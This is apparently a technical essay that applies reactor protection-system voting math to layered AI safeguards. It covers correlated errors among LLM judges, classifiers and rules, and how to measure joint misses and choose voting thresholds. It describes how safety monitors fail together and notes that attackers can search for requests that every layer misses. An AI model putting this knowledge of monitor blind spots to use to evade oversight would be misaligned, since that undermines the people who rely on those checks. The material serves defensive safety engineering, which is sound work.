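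A developer can avoid much of this extra computation by running the layers one after another and stopping once the result is certain. Under 2oo3, two layers that agree decide the result. In the running example, the first two layers disagree on about 2% of benign requests, so the third layer seldom runs, and the average request needs about 2.02 layers. A 1oo2 rule needs about 1.99, because it can let a request through only after both layers have passed it. The third layer therefore adds little computation, although the developer still has to build and maintain it.

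Delays add up when layers run in sequence. If they run in parallel, the delay for a benign request depends on how many layers must pass it. Under a 1oo2 rule, both must pass it, so the delay is that of the slower layer. Under a 2oo3 rule, the request can go through as soon as any two layers pass it, so one slow layer need not delay the answer.

The delay matters most for agents, which may need a check before every action. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) combined fixed rules with a language model judge. On a test of 300 actions, the rules alone took a median of 1.72 milliseconds per action, and adding the judge as a second layer raised the median to 1,461 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would spend almost five minutes waiting for checks.

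### Layers with unequal error rates

When the layers differ, each one needs its own rates, m₁, m₂ and so on for missed harms and f₁, f₂ and so on for false votes. The formulas for a 1ooN rule are short:

missed-harm rate = m₁ · m₂ · … · mN

false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fN)

For NooN, the two exchange places: the product of the individual rates gives the false blocks, and the second formula gives the missed harms. For the rules in between, *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (2017) lists all 2^N possible patterns of votes and multiplies the individual probabilities for each pattern. Adding up the patterns with at least M votes gives the chance of a block. With three layers there are eight patterns, and the false-block rate for 2oo3 comes to:

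f₁f₂ + f₁f₃ + f₂f₃ − 2f₁f₂f₃

Each of the first three terms includes the case in which all three layers flag the request, so the last term subtracts the two extra counts.

Yang's system blocks an action if either the rules or the judge would block it, so its measured results can be compared with the 1oo2 formulas. The table gives the results on a second test of 630 actions, 344 of them dangerous. The prediction assumes that the judge is as accurate inside the system as it was when Yang tested it alone.

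| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Judge alone | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Either can block, predicted | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Either can block, measured | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The measured false-block rate is close to the prediction. The missed-harm rate is nearly three times the prediction, but that 0.3% is only one missed action out of 344, so the test is too small to show whether the rules and the judge fail together. Checking a rate near 0.1% would take several thousand dangerous examples. Yang had also added rules to catch actions that the system initially missed in this test, so the rules would probably miss more in new traffic.

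### When a poor layer makes the vote worse

Suppose a developer has one good layer and considers adding two weaker ones under a 2oo3 rule. The weaker layers correct the good one when it misses a harmful request and both of them catch it. They overrule it wrongly when it catches the request and both of them miss it. The vote is therefore worse than the good layer alone if:

(1 − m₁) · m₂ · m₃ > m₁ · (1 − m₂)(1 − m₃)

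This is a special case of Feld and Grofman's equation for the effect of two more voters on any majority vote, from *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (1984). They do not distinguish between the two kinds of error, so a developer has to apply the test once to missed harms and once to false blocks.

If the good layer misses 10%, adding two equally weak layers raises the missed-harm rate when each misses more than 25%. If it falsely flags 1%, adding them raises the false-block rate when each falsely flags more than about 9.1%. Two layers that each miss 30% and falsely flag 5% would therefore increase missed harms from 100 to 132 a day but reduce false blocks from about 100,000 to about 34,500.

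Giving the better layers more weight can solve this problem. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either good voter alone. If the two good voters decide when they agree, and the other three decide by majority when the good voters disagree, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). Their theorem assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, which is far from true when 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. If one answer is more likely, they keep the weights but change the majority required.

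Asking the same model several times is a cheap way to get more votes, but it does not create independent layers. *SafeLawBench* (2025) found that majority voting over repeated answers improved the average score of 18 out of 20 models on questions about safety. The gain comes from cases in which a model is usually right but sometimes slips. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows what happens in the other cases. The model GPT-OSS-120B judged whether coding work met a list of criteria, up to nine times for each criterion. On 19.8% of the criteria it was wrong more often than right. A single vote on these was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, and a majority of seven 2.4%. (For nine votes the figure is zero, but it had to be, because the same nine votes determined which criteria belonged to this group.)

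### The plant formulas

Plant engineers calculate the probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to the missed-harm rate, and the spurious trip rate, which is the expected number of spurious trips per hour. Four quantities go into the formulas:

- λD is the rate at which a channel develops hidden faults that keep it from voting to trip, in failures per hour.
- T is the proof test interval, the time between the tests that reveal these faults.
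- λS is the rate at which a channel develops faults that make it vote to trip without cause.
- R is the mean time needed to repair such a fault.

The table leaves out shared causes of failure. The formulas in the first column come from *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a chapter of university course notes, and those in the second come from Ye.

| Rule | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per hour |
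|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λD·T/2 | λS |
| 1oo2 | (λD·T)²/3 | 2λS |
| 2oo2 | λD·T | 2λS²·R |
| 1oo3 | (λD·T)³/4 | 3λS |
| 2oo3 | (λD·T)² | 6λS²·R |
| 2oo4 | (λD·T)³ | 12λS²·R |

The formulas for any MooN rule are:

probability of failure on demand = C(N, N − M + 1) · (λD·T)^(N − M + 1) / (N − M + 2)

spurious trip rate = M · C(N, M) · λS^M · R^(M − 1)

Both are approximations for small values of λD·T and λS·R.

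At time t after a test, a channel has a hidden fault with a probability of about λD·t. This grows from zero to λD·T just before the next test, so it averages λD·T/2. A 1oo2 pair fails only if both channels have a fault, which has a probability of (λD·t)² at time t and an average of (λD·T)²/3. A 2oo3 arrangement fails if any two of its channels have a fault. Three channels form three pairs, so the plant formula gives 2oo3 three times the failure probability of 1oo2. In the AI example, the probabilities are 2.8% for 2oo3 and 1% for 1oo2. The ratio is 2.8 instead of 3 because the plant formula counts the rare case of three faults once for each pair.

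Multiplying the two channels' average failure probabilities would give (λD·T)²/4, which is too low if engineers test both channels on the same day. Although the channels share no cause of failure in this calculation, both are then most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the next test. Testing the second channel halfway between tests of the first reduces the pair's failure probability by about 38%, according to the course notes.

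A 1oo2 arrangement doubles the spurious trip rate because either channel can trip the plant as soon as it develops a false vote. The rate is therefore λS + λS, and fast repair doesn't reduce it. In the AI example, the false-block rate is 1.99% rather than 2% because a request that both layers flag produces only one block.

Under 2oo3, a single false vote does not trip the plant. First false votes occur at a rate of 3λS, since any of the three channels can produce one. The plant trips only if one of the other two channels also votes falsely before technicians repair the first, which has a probability of about 2λS·R. Lundteigen and Rausand multiply the rate by this probability to get a false trip rate of 6λS²·R. In an AI system, the two false votes have to fall on the same request rather than overlap in time.

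Suppose each channel develops each kind of fault once every million hours, engineers test it once a year, and a repair takes 24 hours. A single channel then fails on 1 demand in about 230, 1oo2 on 1 in 39,000, and 2oo3 on 1 in 13,000. Spurious trips occur once every 114 years with a single channel and once every 57 years with 1oo2. For 2oo3, the formula gives one spurious trip every 790,000 years, approximately.

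A real plant will probably have a spurious trip sooner than these calculations predict. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that uncritical calculations can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. They use the results to compare designs, not as true values. Ye notes that engineers can usually neglect independent double failures when a trip needs two or more votes. The spurious trip rate is then approximately the single-channel rate multiplied by the beta factor, the share of failures that channels have in common.

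## Correcting the calculation for layers that fail together

The formulas for independent layers leave out most of what makes a real protection system fail. Eide and colleagues put the Westinghouse system's failure probability at 2.2 in 100,000 demands and attribute about 95% of it to common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several redundant parts.

### Shared failures in reactors

The protection system worked in all 1,845 unplanned trips at the Westinghouse reactors from 1984 through 1995, so Eide and colleagues could not estimate its failure probability simply by counting failures. The statistical method they used treats such a record as half a failure, which gives a probability of about 2.7 in 10,000, with a plausible range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Counting 3,262 system tests as further demands lowered the estimate only to about 1 in 10,000.

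They therefore calculated a more precise figure from the failure probabilities of individual parts. Engineers reviewed about 15,000 failure records, counted the failures that would have stopped each part from doing its job, and divided that count by the number of times the part had been tested or used. They combined the results in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from "the reactor does not shut down" and works back to every combination of part failures that would cause it. The calculation multiplies the probabilities when several parts must all fail, and roughly adds them when any one failure is enough. Each shared cause of failure is a separate event in the tree, with a probability based on records of similar parts that failed together.

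The biggest contributor was a pair of electronic cards, one in each train, that signal the trip breakers to open. A single card failed twice in 7,424 demands, which gives a failure probability of about 3.4 in 10,000. If the two cards failed independently, both would fail on about 1 demand in 9 million. The probability of a shared failure is about 1 in 100,000, which is nearly 90 times as high and makes up 46% of the system's total. Only about 3% of a card's failures have to be shared to produce that figure. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while it was shut down, and staff found the fault before the restart.

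Adding channels does not remove the problem. The 2oo4 vote on pressure fails only if at least three of the four bistables fail. Each bistable fails on about 7.5 in 10,000 demands, so if failures were independent, at least three would fail together on fewer than 2 demands in a billion. Shared causes are estimated to make at least three fail on 12 demands in a million, which is about 7,000 times as often.

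The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives a failure probability of 5.8 in a million for another design, with less than 0.1% of it from independent failures. In the most serious event, in 1984, an unsuitable seating material affected all the solenoid valves of one type needed to insert the control rods. For a third manufacturer, the commission's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* gives 6.5 to 7.5 in a million, about 99% of it from common causes. It also attributes about 80% of the common-cause events at all manufacturers' plants to ordinary wear or parts drifting out of specification, 7% to design and manufacturing, and 6% to human error. Most of these events left the parts degraded but still working.

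An operator can also trip the reactor by hand, but this helps only when the manual signal bypasses the parts that failed. In the Westinghouse design, the signal bypasses the two cards, so it cuts the failure probability by about 75%. In the General Electric design, it cannot help when the solenoid valves have failed, and the reduction is only about 55%. In one Combustion Engineering design, the reduction is 13%.

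### The running example with half of each error shared

The beta factor is the share of a layer's failures that have a cause in common with the other layers. For the two Westinghouse cards, it is about 3%. If 3% of the hidden faults in the previous section's plant calculation hit all channels at once, 1oo2 fails on about 1 demand in 6,400 instead of 1 in 39,000, and 2oo3 fails on about 1 in 4,900 instead of 1 in 13,000.

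Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Suppose each layer misses a share m of harmful requests, and β is the beta factor. On a share s = β·m of the requests, the shared cause makes every layer miss. On the rest, the layers miss independently, each at the rate q = (m − s)/(1 − s), which keeps every layer's total at m. Then:

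missed-harm rate = s + (1 − s) × (the independent formula, with q in place of m)

False blocks follow the same equation with f in place of m. The voting rule affects only the second term, because any rule gives the wrong result when all the layers are wrong.

Suppose a shared cause accounts for half of each error rate in the running example. For misses, s is 5% and q is about 5.26%. Two layers then both miss 5% + 95% × 0.0526², or about 5.3%, of harmful requests. The table compares the results with those for independent layers at the same daily traffic.

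| Rule | Missed harms, independent | Missed harms, half shared | False blocks, independent | False blocks, half shared | Missed harms per day, half shared | False blocks per day, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 100 | about 100,000 |
| 1oo2 | 1% | 5.3% | 1.99% | 1.50% | 53 | about 150,000 |
| 2oo2 | 19% | 14.7% | 0.01% | 0.50% | 147 | about 50,000 |
| 1oo3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 2.97% | 1.99% | 50 | about 199,000 |
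| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% | 0.51% | 58 | about 51,000 |
| 2oo4 | 0.37% | 5.1% | 0.06% | 0.51% | 51 | about 51,000 |

Apart from 2oo2, every rule with several layers now misses between 5.0% and 5.8% of harmful requests, so the choice among these rules has little effect on misses. With independent layers, the 2oo3 rule cut false blocks by a factor of about 34 compared with a single layer, but now it only halves them. Fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct, down from about a quarter.

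It still compares well with 1oo2. Moving from 2oo3 to 1oo2 catches five more harms a day and adds about 99,000 false blocks, or nearly 20,000 for each additional harm caught. With independent layers, the price was about 11,000. (The 1oo2 rule itself causes fewer false blocks than before, because the layers' false flags now coincide more often.)

Adding layers cannot bring the missed-harm rate below s. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of stacking safety techniques by multiplying ten failure probabilities of 10% to get 1 in 10 billion. The paper states that this calculation assumes independence. If half of each technique's failures came from one shared cause, all ten would fail together in 5% of cases.

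The beta factor assumes that a shared cause disables every layer, which is often too pessimistic. Eide and colleagues used a finer set of parameters that allows for causes affecting only some channels. They estimated the probability of a shared cause disabling at least two of three pressure bistables at 42 in a million, compared with 12 in a million for at least three of four.

### Correlation between two layers

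A developer who has tested two layers on the same requests does not need to know the causes of their errors. The correlation r between their misses is enough to calculate how often both miss. It is zero if the layers miss independently. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it, the joint rate is:

rate at which both miss = m₁m₂ + r · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

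The second term is the covariance of the two misses. If both layers miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate rises linearly from 1% at r = 0 to 10% at r = 1. The running example's 5.3% corresponds to r of about 0.47. Applied to false votes, the same formula gives the rate at which both layers flag a benign request, which is the false-block rate of 2oo2. Subtracting that rate from f₁ + f₂ gives the false-block rate of 1oo2.

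When two layers have different error rates, the correlation between their errors is below 1 even if the errors overlap as much as possible. Suppose one layer misses 10% of harmful requests, another misses 50%, and the second misses everything the first does. The second layer then adds no protection, but the correlation is only 0.33. A developer who reads 0.33 as moderate overlap would add the second layer for no benefit.

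With three layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the result. Suppose each layer misses 10% and every pair has a correlation of 0.47. If the overlap comes from a cause that affects all three layers, 2oo3 misses 5.8%, as in the table. But the same correlations can also arise when nearly every request missed by any layer is missed by exactly two, and which two varies. Then 2oo3 misses 14.7%, more than a single layer, while 1oo3 misses only the roughly 0.5% that all three layers miss.

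### Hard requests

Layers can fail together even if they share no components. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Eckhardt and Lee explained this with a difficulty function, which gives for every input x the probability θ(x) that a newly written version fails on it. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

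rate at which both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together at a higher rate than the product of their individual failure rates, even though neither influences the other.

Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each layer misses 42% of those. The average miss rate is 10%, as in the running example. The layers err independently on any one request, but together they miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%, instead of 1%. Almost all of these joint misses are hard requests, such as harmful questions in an obscure language or in technical terms that few classifiers have seen.

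Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The covariance of the two functions then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If a different 20% of requests are hard for the second layer, and the first layer's hard requests are easy for it, the two together miss only about 0.36%, less than independent layers would. This is the theoretical case for combining different kinds of detectors.

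*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a large test of both models by van der Meulen and Revilla, who paired thousands of programs that anonymous programmers had submitted to a contest website. Using different programming languages helped because programmers made different mistakes in each. The survey also notes that Salako and Strigini challenged the models' assumption that versions are drawn independently. AI layers probably violate this assumption whenever a developer trains several of them on the same examples.

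According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Bishop identified ambiguities and omissions in the specification as important sources of shared faults. If a developer's written policy omits a type of harm, every classifier trained on that policy may let that harm through, however different the classifiers are. A test set labelled using the same policy would not reveal the gap.

### How often language models err together

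Most measurements of joint errors come from models that answer exam questions or judge other models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate pairs agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

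These figures concern which wrong answer the models choose. A safeguard has only two verdicts, so two layers that are both wrong always agree, and what matters is how often they are wrong on the same request. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

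Mixing model families helped very little. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli's panel included models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o, but newer ones do no better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation of their errors was 0.56. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was only about 0.07. But the small model was wrong on about a third of the pairs, so the low correlation does not make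 it a good choice to pair with a frontier model.

The closest test to the running example is by Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. It uses the fixed rules of AgentTrust and several language model judges, which all judged the same 560 dangerous agent actions. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, each missed 59 actions, or 10.5%:

| | Opus catches | Opus misses |
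|---|---|---|
| Haiku catches | 471 | 30 |
| Haiku misses | 30 | 29 |

These two judges both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%, whereas independent judges would have shared about 6 misses. If either judge could block an action, the system would miss those 29, and if both had to agree, it would miss 89, or 15.9%. The running example, which assumes that half of each error is shared, gives similar rates of 5.3% and 14.7%. The beta factor, the share of each judge's misses that came from a shared cause, was about 46%, so the assumption of one half is realistic for two judges of this kind.

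The rules, by contrast, failed almost independently of the Opus judge. They missed 13.4% of the actions, and both layers missed the same 7 actions, close to the 8 that independence predicts. Yang also scored the layers more strictly, counting a dangerous action as missed if a layer only referred it to a human. On that basis, three Claude judges all missed the same 32 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge reduced this to 19, and also adding the rules reduced it to 2.

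A layer's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it would add to the combined system. Adding a set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every three-judge panel combined with the rules missed the same actions as before, because the judges had already caught everything the new rules caught.

Yang's tests detected no correlation between rules and judges, but they were too small to rule one out, and Yang does not claim that the two are independent. The rule layer missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other areas that the standard rules were not written for. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, every layer missed more than half, and the combined miss rate for the rules and a judge was about midway between the rates expected under independence and complete overlap.

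Researchers disagree on how much of the correlation between models comes from hard cases. If most of it does, replacing one model with another from a different company will help little, and developers should look for detectors that fail on different cases. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and found that this explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main test. Yang measured difficulty by how many other layers missed an action and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to it, depending on which layers counted and how. Human disagreement is probably a poor measure of what is hard for a model, which may account for part of the difference. For a developer, the practical evidence is more useful than the causes. In Yang's test, a second language model judge added little, whichever company made it, and a different kind of detector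 added a lot where it covered the subject.

### The effective number of votes

Kohli summarises the nine judges as 2.18 effective votes. The number comes from survey statistics, where it measures how much information a sample loses when its members resemble one another. If n judges each err at the rate p and their errors have an average correlation r, the variance of their average error is:

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

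For independent judges, the second factor is 1. The effective number is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 9 and r = 0.391, the effective number of votes is 9/4.13, or 2.18. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so adding judges with this correlation can never bring it above about 2.6. The first five judges already provide 1.96. For the three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' study, the effective number is 1.4.

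The formula is a convenient reminder not to count each layer as a full vote, but it does not predict how often a safeguard fails. In the running example, the three layers' misses have a correlation of 0.47, which makes 1.54 effective votes. A 1oo3 rule misses 5.0% of harmful requests in this case, more than the 2.9% obtained by raising 0.1 to the power of 1.54. The two figures differ because the effective number describes the spread of an average, while the miss rate under 1oo3 depends on how often all the layers fail at once.

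A panel with a low effective number can still outperform its individual judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data with 21 judge configurations that amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel did better than any one judge. Conversely, Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five open-weight models to six frontier models, but the majority of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only the three frontier models from different companies.

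The effective number can even rise while decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues left the votes of ten judges unchanged but reversed the reference answers on selected items, so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong together. Reversing 20% of the answers lowered the measured correlation from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the effective number from 3.4 to 6.0, yet the majority was wrong on nearly all the reversed items. Averaging the correlation over all pairs of judges hides a small group that always errs together and can swing the vote.

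The published correlations also combine all errors into one figure. A judge that picks the better of two responses has no equivalent of a missed harm or a false block. Two safeguards may miss the same harmful requests because neither can decode the code they are written in, but falsely flag different benign ones. The developer therefore needs one correlation for harmful requests and another for benign ones.

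### Measuring joint errors

Without a joint test, individual error rates are a poor guide to the combined error rate. If three layers each falsely flag 1% of benign requests, 2oo3 voting may block anywhere from 0% to 1.5% of those requests, depending on how often the false flags coincide. A joint test narrows this range.

The developer first collects a set of harmful cases and a set of benign ones, and people label them according to the written policy. Every layer then has to give a verdict on every case, so the test has to keep running each case after a layer flags it, without sending anything to a user. If the model refuses a harmful request, the output classifier receives only the refusal, so its verdict does not show whether it would have caught a harmful answer.

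All layers must judge the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that researchers often let an attacker write new prompts against each defence and then compare which harmful goals succeeded. This shows whether the attacker can achieve the same goals against each defence, but not whether one prompt would get past both. Testing the assembled system is also worthwhile, because one layer can change the input to the next, for instance by adding text to the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from separate tests of the layers that their seven-layer system would refuse 60% of benign prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%.

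The next step is to count how often each pattern of votes occurs, separately for harmful and benign cases. The developer can calculate the error rate of any voting rule directly from these counts. For 2oo3, the missed harms are the harmful cases with no flag or one flag, and the false blocks are the benign cases with two or three flags. The calculation needs no correlation, beta factor or assumption about causes. The counts also show the cases in which two layers fail together, which an average correlation would hide.

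Two details of record-keeping changed results in Yang's study. One judge often referred actions to a human instead of blocking them, and five conclusions reversed depending on whether these referrals counted as catches or misses. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as a block, or report both versions. Yang also recorded which model answered each call and found that an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, had handled 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5. The substitution affected some types of cases far more than others, and most of the affected batches showed no other sign of it.

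Joint misses are rare, so the counts need bounds. If the layers jointly miss a share p of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with zero joint misses is the p for which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Zero joint misses in 300 harmful cases therefore supports only the claim that the joint miss rate is below 1%. In the running example, that could still mean up to 10 missed harms a day. A single joint miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To support a rate below 0.1%, which three independent layers would achieve under 1oo3, the developer needs about 3,000 harmful cases without a joint miss. In one of Yang's collections, no single judge missed an action that the rules also missed, but the collection has only 129 dangerous actions, so this supports only a joint miss rate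 below 2.3%.

When there are joint misses, the developer can report an exact 95% interval for their rate. The two judges both missed 29 of 560 cases, which gives an interval of about 3.5% to 7.4%, well above the 1.1% expected if they were independent. The rules and the Opus judge had 7 joint misses, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 2.6%. That interval includes the 1.4% expected if they were independent, but also rates nearly twice as high.

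Benign cases are easier to collect. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, almost any random sample of traffic will do, and people need to check only the requests that at least one layer flagged. Among 10,000 benign requests, two independent layers that each falsely flag 1% would both flag about one request. If half of their false flags had a shared cause, they would both flag about 50, so a sample of this size easily distinguishes the two cases.

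The bounds hold only for requests like those in the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one guard model was right on 85.3% of a full test set but on only 33.8% of new prompts not taken from public datasets. So a bound based on three hundred cases copied from a public benchmark may be far too low for real traffic. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests are not much better, because errors recur on similar requests. An attacker who looks for requests that every layer misses will find them more often than any random sample suggests.

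## Choosing the vote and the thresholds for each kind of harm

The best arrangement depends on both the error rates and how many false blocks the developer would accept to stop one more harmful request. In the running example, 1oo2 misses fewer harms than 2oo3 but blocks far more benign requests.

### The expected-cost rule

The standard method is to put a cost on each error and choose the arrangement with the lowest expected cost. If b is the base rate, the expected cost per request is:

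b × missed-harm rate × cost of a missed harm + (1 − b) × false-block rate × cost of a false block

Statisticians call this the Bayes risk. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) minimised it to combine the votes of four detectors, which used writing style, apps, browsing and location to judge whether a phone was still being used by its owner.

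Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice, so it is convenient to measure a missed harm in false blocks. Call this ratio the price of a missed harm. An arrangement that misses less and blocks more is worth having if:

price > (1 − b)/b × (increase in false-block rate)/(decrease in missed-harm rate)

In the running example, moving from 2oo3 to 1oo2 adds about 11,000 false blocks for each additional harm caught, or about 20,000 if half of each error is shared. The move is therefore worthwhile only if one missed harm is worse than that many false blocks. The base rate matters even more. With independent layers, the break-even number is only 108 false blocks when 1 request in 100 is harmful, and over a million when 1 in a million is.

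A developer with three equally good layers has no reason to choose 1oo2 at any of these prices, except to save computation. Suppose the system picks two of the three layers at random for each request and blocks if either flags it. If two or three layers would have flagged the request, the system always blocks it. If only one would have, the system blocks it two times out of three. So 1oo2 behaves like 2oo3 on a third of requests and like 1oo3 on the rest. Its cost always lies between theirs, so whenever 1oo2 is better than 2oo3, 1oo3 is better still.

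With three independent layers, 2oo3 has the lowest expected loss if a missed harm is between about 12 and about 11,000 times as bad as a false block. If half of each error is shared, the range is about 54 to 20,000, and below 54 having no safeguard would be better than any of the three-layer votes. The ratio is largely a judgement because there is little published evidence on the damage done by false blocks, but the ranges are wide enough that someone who puts it at 100 and someone who puts it at 5,000 should both choose 2oo3. With four layers, 2oo4 is best from about 120 to 108,000, or from about 105 to 375,000 if half of each error is shared.

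### Why shared errors change the break-even price

The rules 2oo3 and 1oo3 treat a request differently only if exactly one layer flags it. If the layers are independent, 27 harmful requests and about 294,000 benign ones fall into this group each day. Blocking them all would cause nearly 11,000 false blocks for each harmful request stopped.

If half of each error is shared, the number of benign requests with a single flag falls by half, to about 148,000, because false flags now often coincide. The number of harmful requests with a single flag falls by almost three quarters, to about 7.5, because a harmful request that gets past two layers usually gets past the third as well. A single flag is then weaker evidence of harm, and acting on it causes nearly 20,000 false blocks for each harmful request it stops.

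Correlation can also lower the break-even point. If the layers share half of their misses but their false flags are independent, the break-even point is about 39,000. If they share half of their false flags but their misses are independent, it is about 5,500. So a developer that has measured only one of the two correlations can't tell whether assuming independence overstates or understates the break-even point.

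### Ceilings when people dispute the costs

The harm from some errors is too uncertain for people to agree on its size. Reasonable people can differ by a factor of a thousand on how many blocked chemistry homework questions would be as bad as one missed request about a pathogen. In such cases, the developer can set a ceiling on each error rate and reject every arrangement that exceeds either ceiling. The maximum spurious trip rate in IEC 61511 is a ceiling of this kind.

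Suppose the ceilings are 1% for missed harms and 0.1% for false blocks. With independent layers, 1oo2 and 1oo3 exceed the ceiling for false blocks, while 2oo2 and 2oo3 exceed the ceiling for missed harms. Only 2oo4 meets both, with 0.37% missed harms and 0.06% false blocks. If the layers share half of their errors of each kind, no arrangement meets either ceiling, because the shared errors alone produce 5% missed harms and 0.5% false blocks. The developer then has to find a better or different kind of layer, or justify higher ceilings.

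The developer should compare each ceiling with the upper bound from the joint test, because a small test can give a low estimate by luck.

Even with a ceiling on each kind of error, missed harms still have to be weighed against false blocks. Two arrangements may both pass, and a strict ceiling can exclude one that is slightly over one limit but far better on the other error. It is therefore sensible to calculate the expected loss as well, using the lowest and the highest relative weight for a missed harm that anyone involved will defend. If the same arrangement has the lowest expected loss at both weights, the disagreement about weights does not affect the choice.

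### Several voting rules in one plant

Westinghouse plants do not apply one voting rule to every danger. Eide and colleagues list 16 representative trip signals for a plant with four coolant loops, including these:

| Signal | Votes needed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux, source range | 1 of 2 sensors | Prevent an unintended power increase while the reactor is subcritical or at low power |
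| High neutron flux, power range | 2 of 4 sensors | Limit the maximum power |
| Low coolant flow | 2 of 3 sensors in any one of four loops | Ensure enough flow to remove heat from the core |
| Low water level in a steam generator | 1 of 2 level sensors and 1 of 2 flow mismatches, in the same steam generator | Anticipate the loss of the heat sink |
| Turbine trip | 2 of 3 signals of low oil pressure, or 4 of 4 stop valves shut | Remove the heat source if the turbine stops taking steam |

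The list gives the purpose of each signal but not the reason for the number of votes it requires. The electricity lost to a spurious trip may explain some of the differences. A reactor produces little or no electricity during startup, so acting on a single vote risks less output then than at full power. The study left out spurious trips, so it cannot show whether the one-vote signals cause more of them.

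Several rules also specify which votes count together. Two low-flow readings trip the reactor if they come from the same loop, but not if they come from different loops, where each is more likely to be a sensor fault. The steam generator signal requires two kinds of evidence, a low water level and a mismatch between the steam leaving and the water entering, so low level readings alone never trigger it.

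### One out of two taken twice

General Electric reactors use a similar structure for four channels that measure the same thing. *General Electric Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984–1995* (Eide, Calley and colleagues, 1999) describes it for a representative plant, Peach Bottom 2. Channels A and C feed trip system A, and channels B and D feed trip system B. The reactor trips if at least one channel in each system detects a dangerous condition ((A or C) and (B or D)). Engineers call this "one out of two taken twice".

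As with 2oo4, a single false vote cannot trip the reactor under General Electric's logic, and a single dead channel cannot prevent a trip. Four channels form six pairs, and 2oo4 trips on any of them, but General Electric's logic does not trip on A and C alone or on B and D alone. Two dead channels can therefore prevent a trip if they belong to the same trip system, while 2oo4 fails only when three are dead.

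With four independent layers and the running example's error rates, General Electric's logic misses 2.0% of harmful requests and blocks 0.04% of benign ones, while 2oo4 misses 0.37% and blocks 0.06%. 2oo4 is the better choice if a missed harm is more than about 120 times as bad as a false block.

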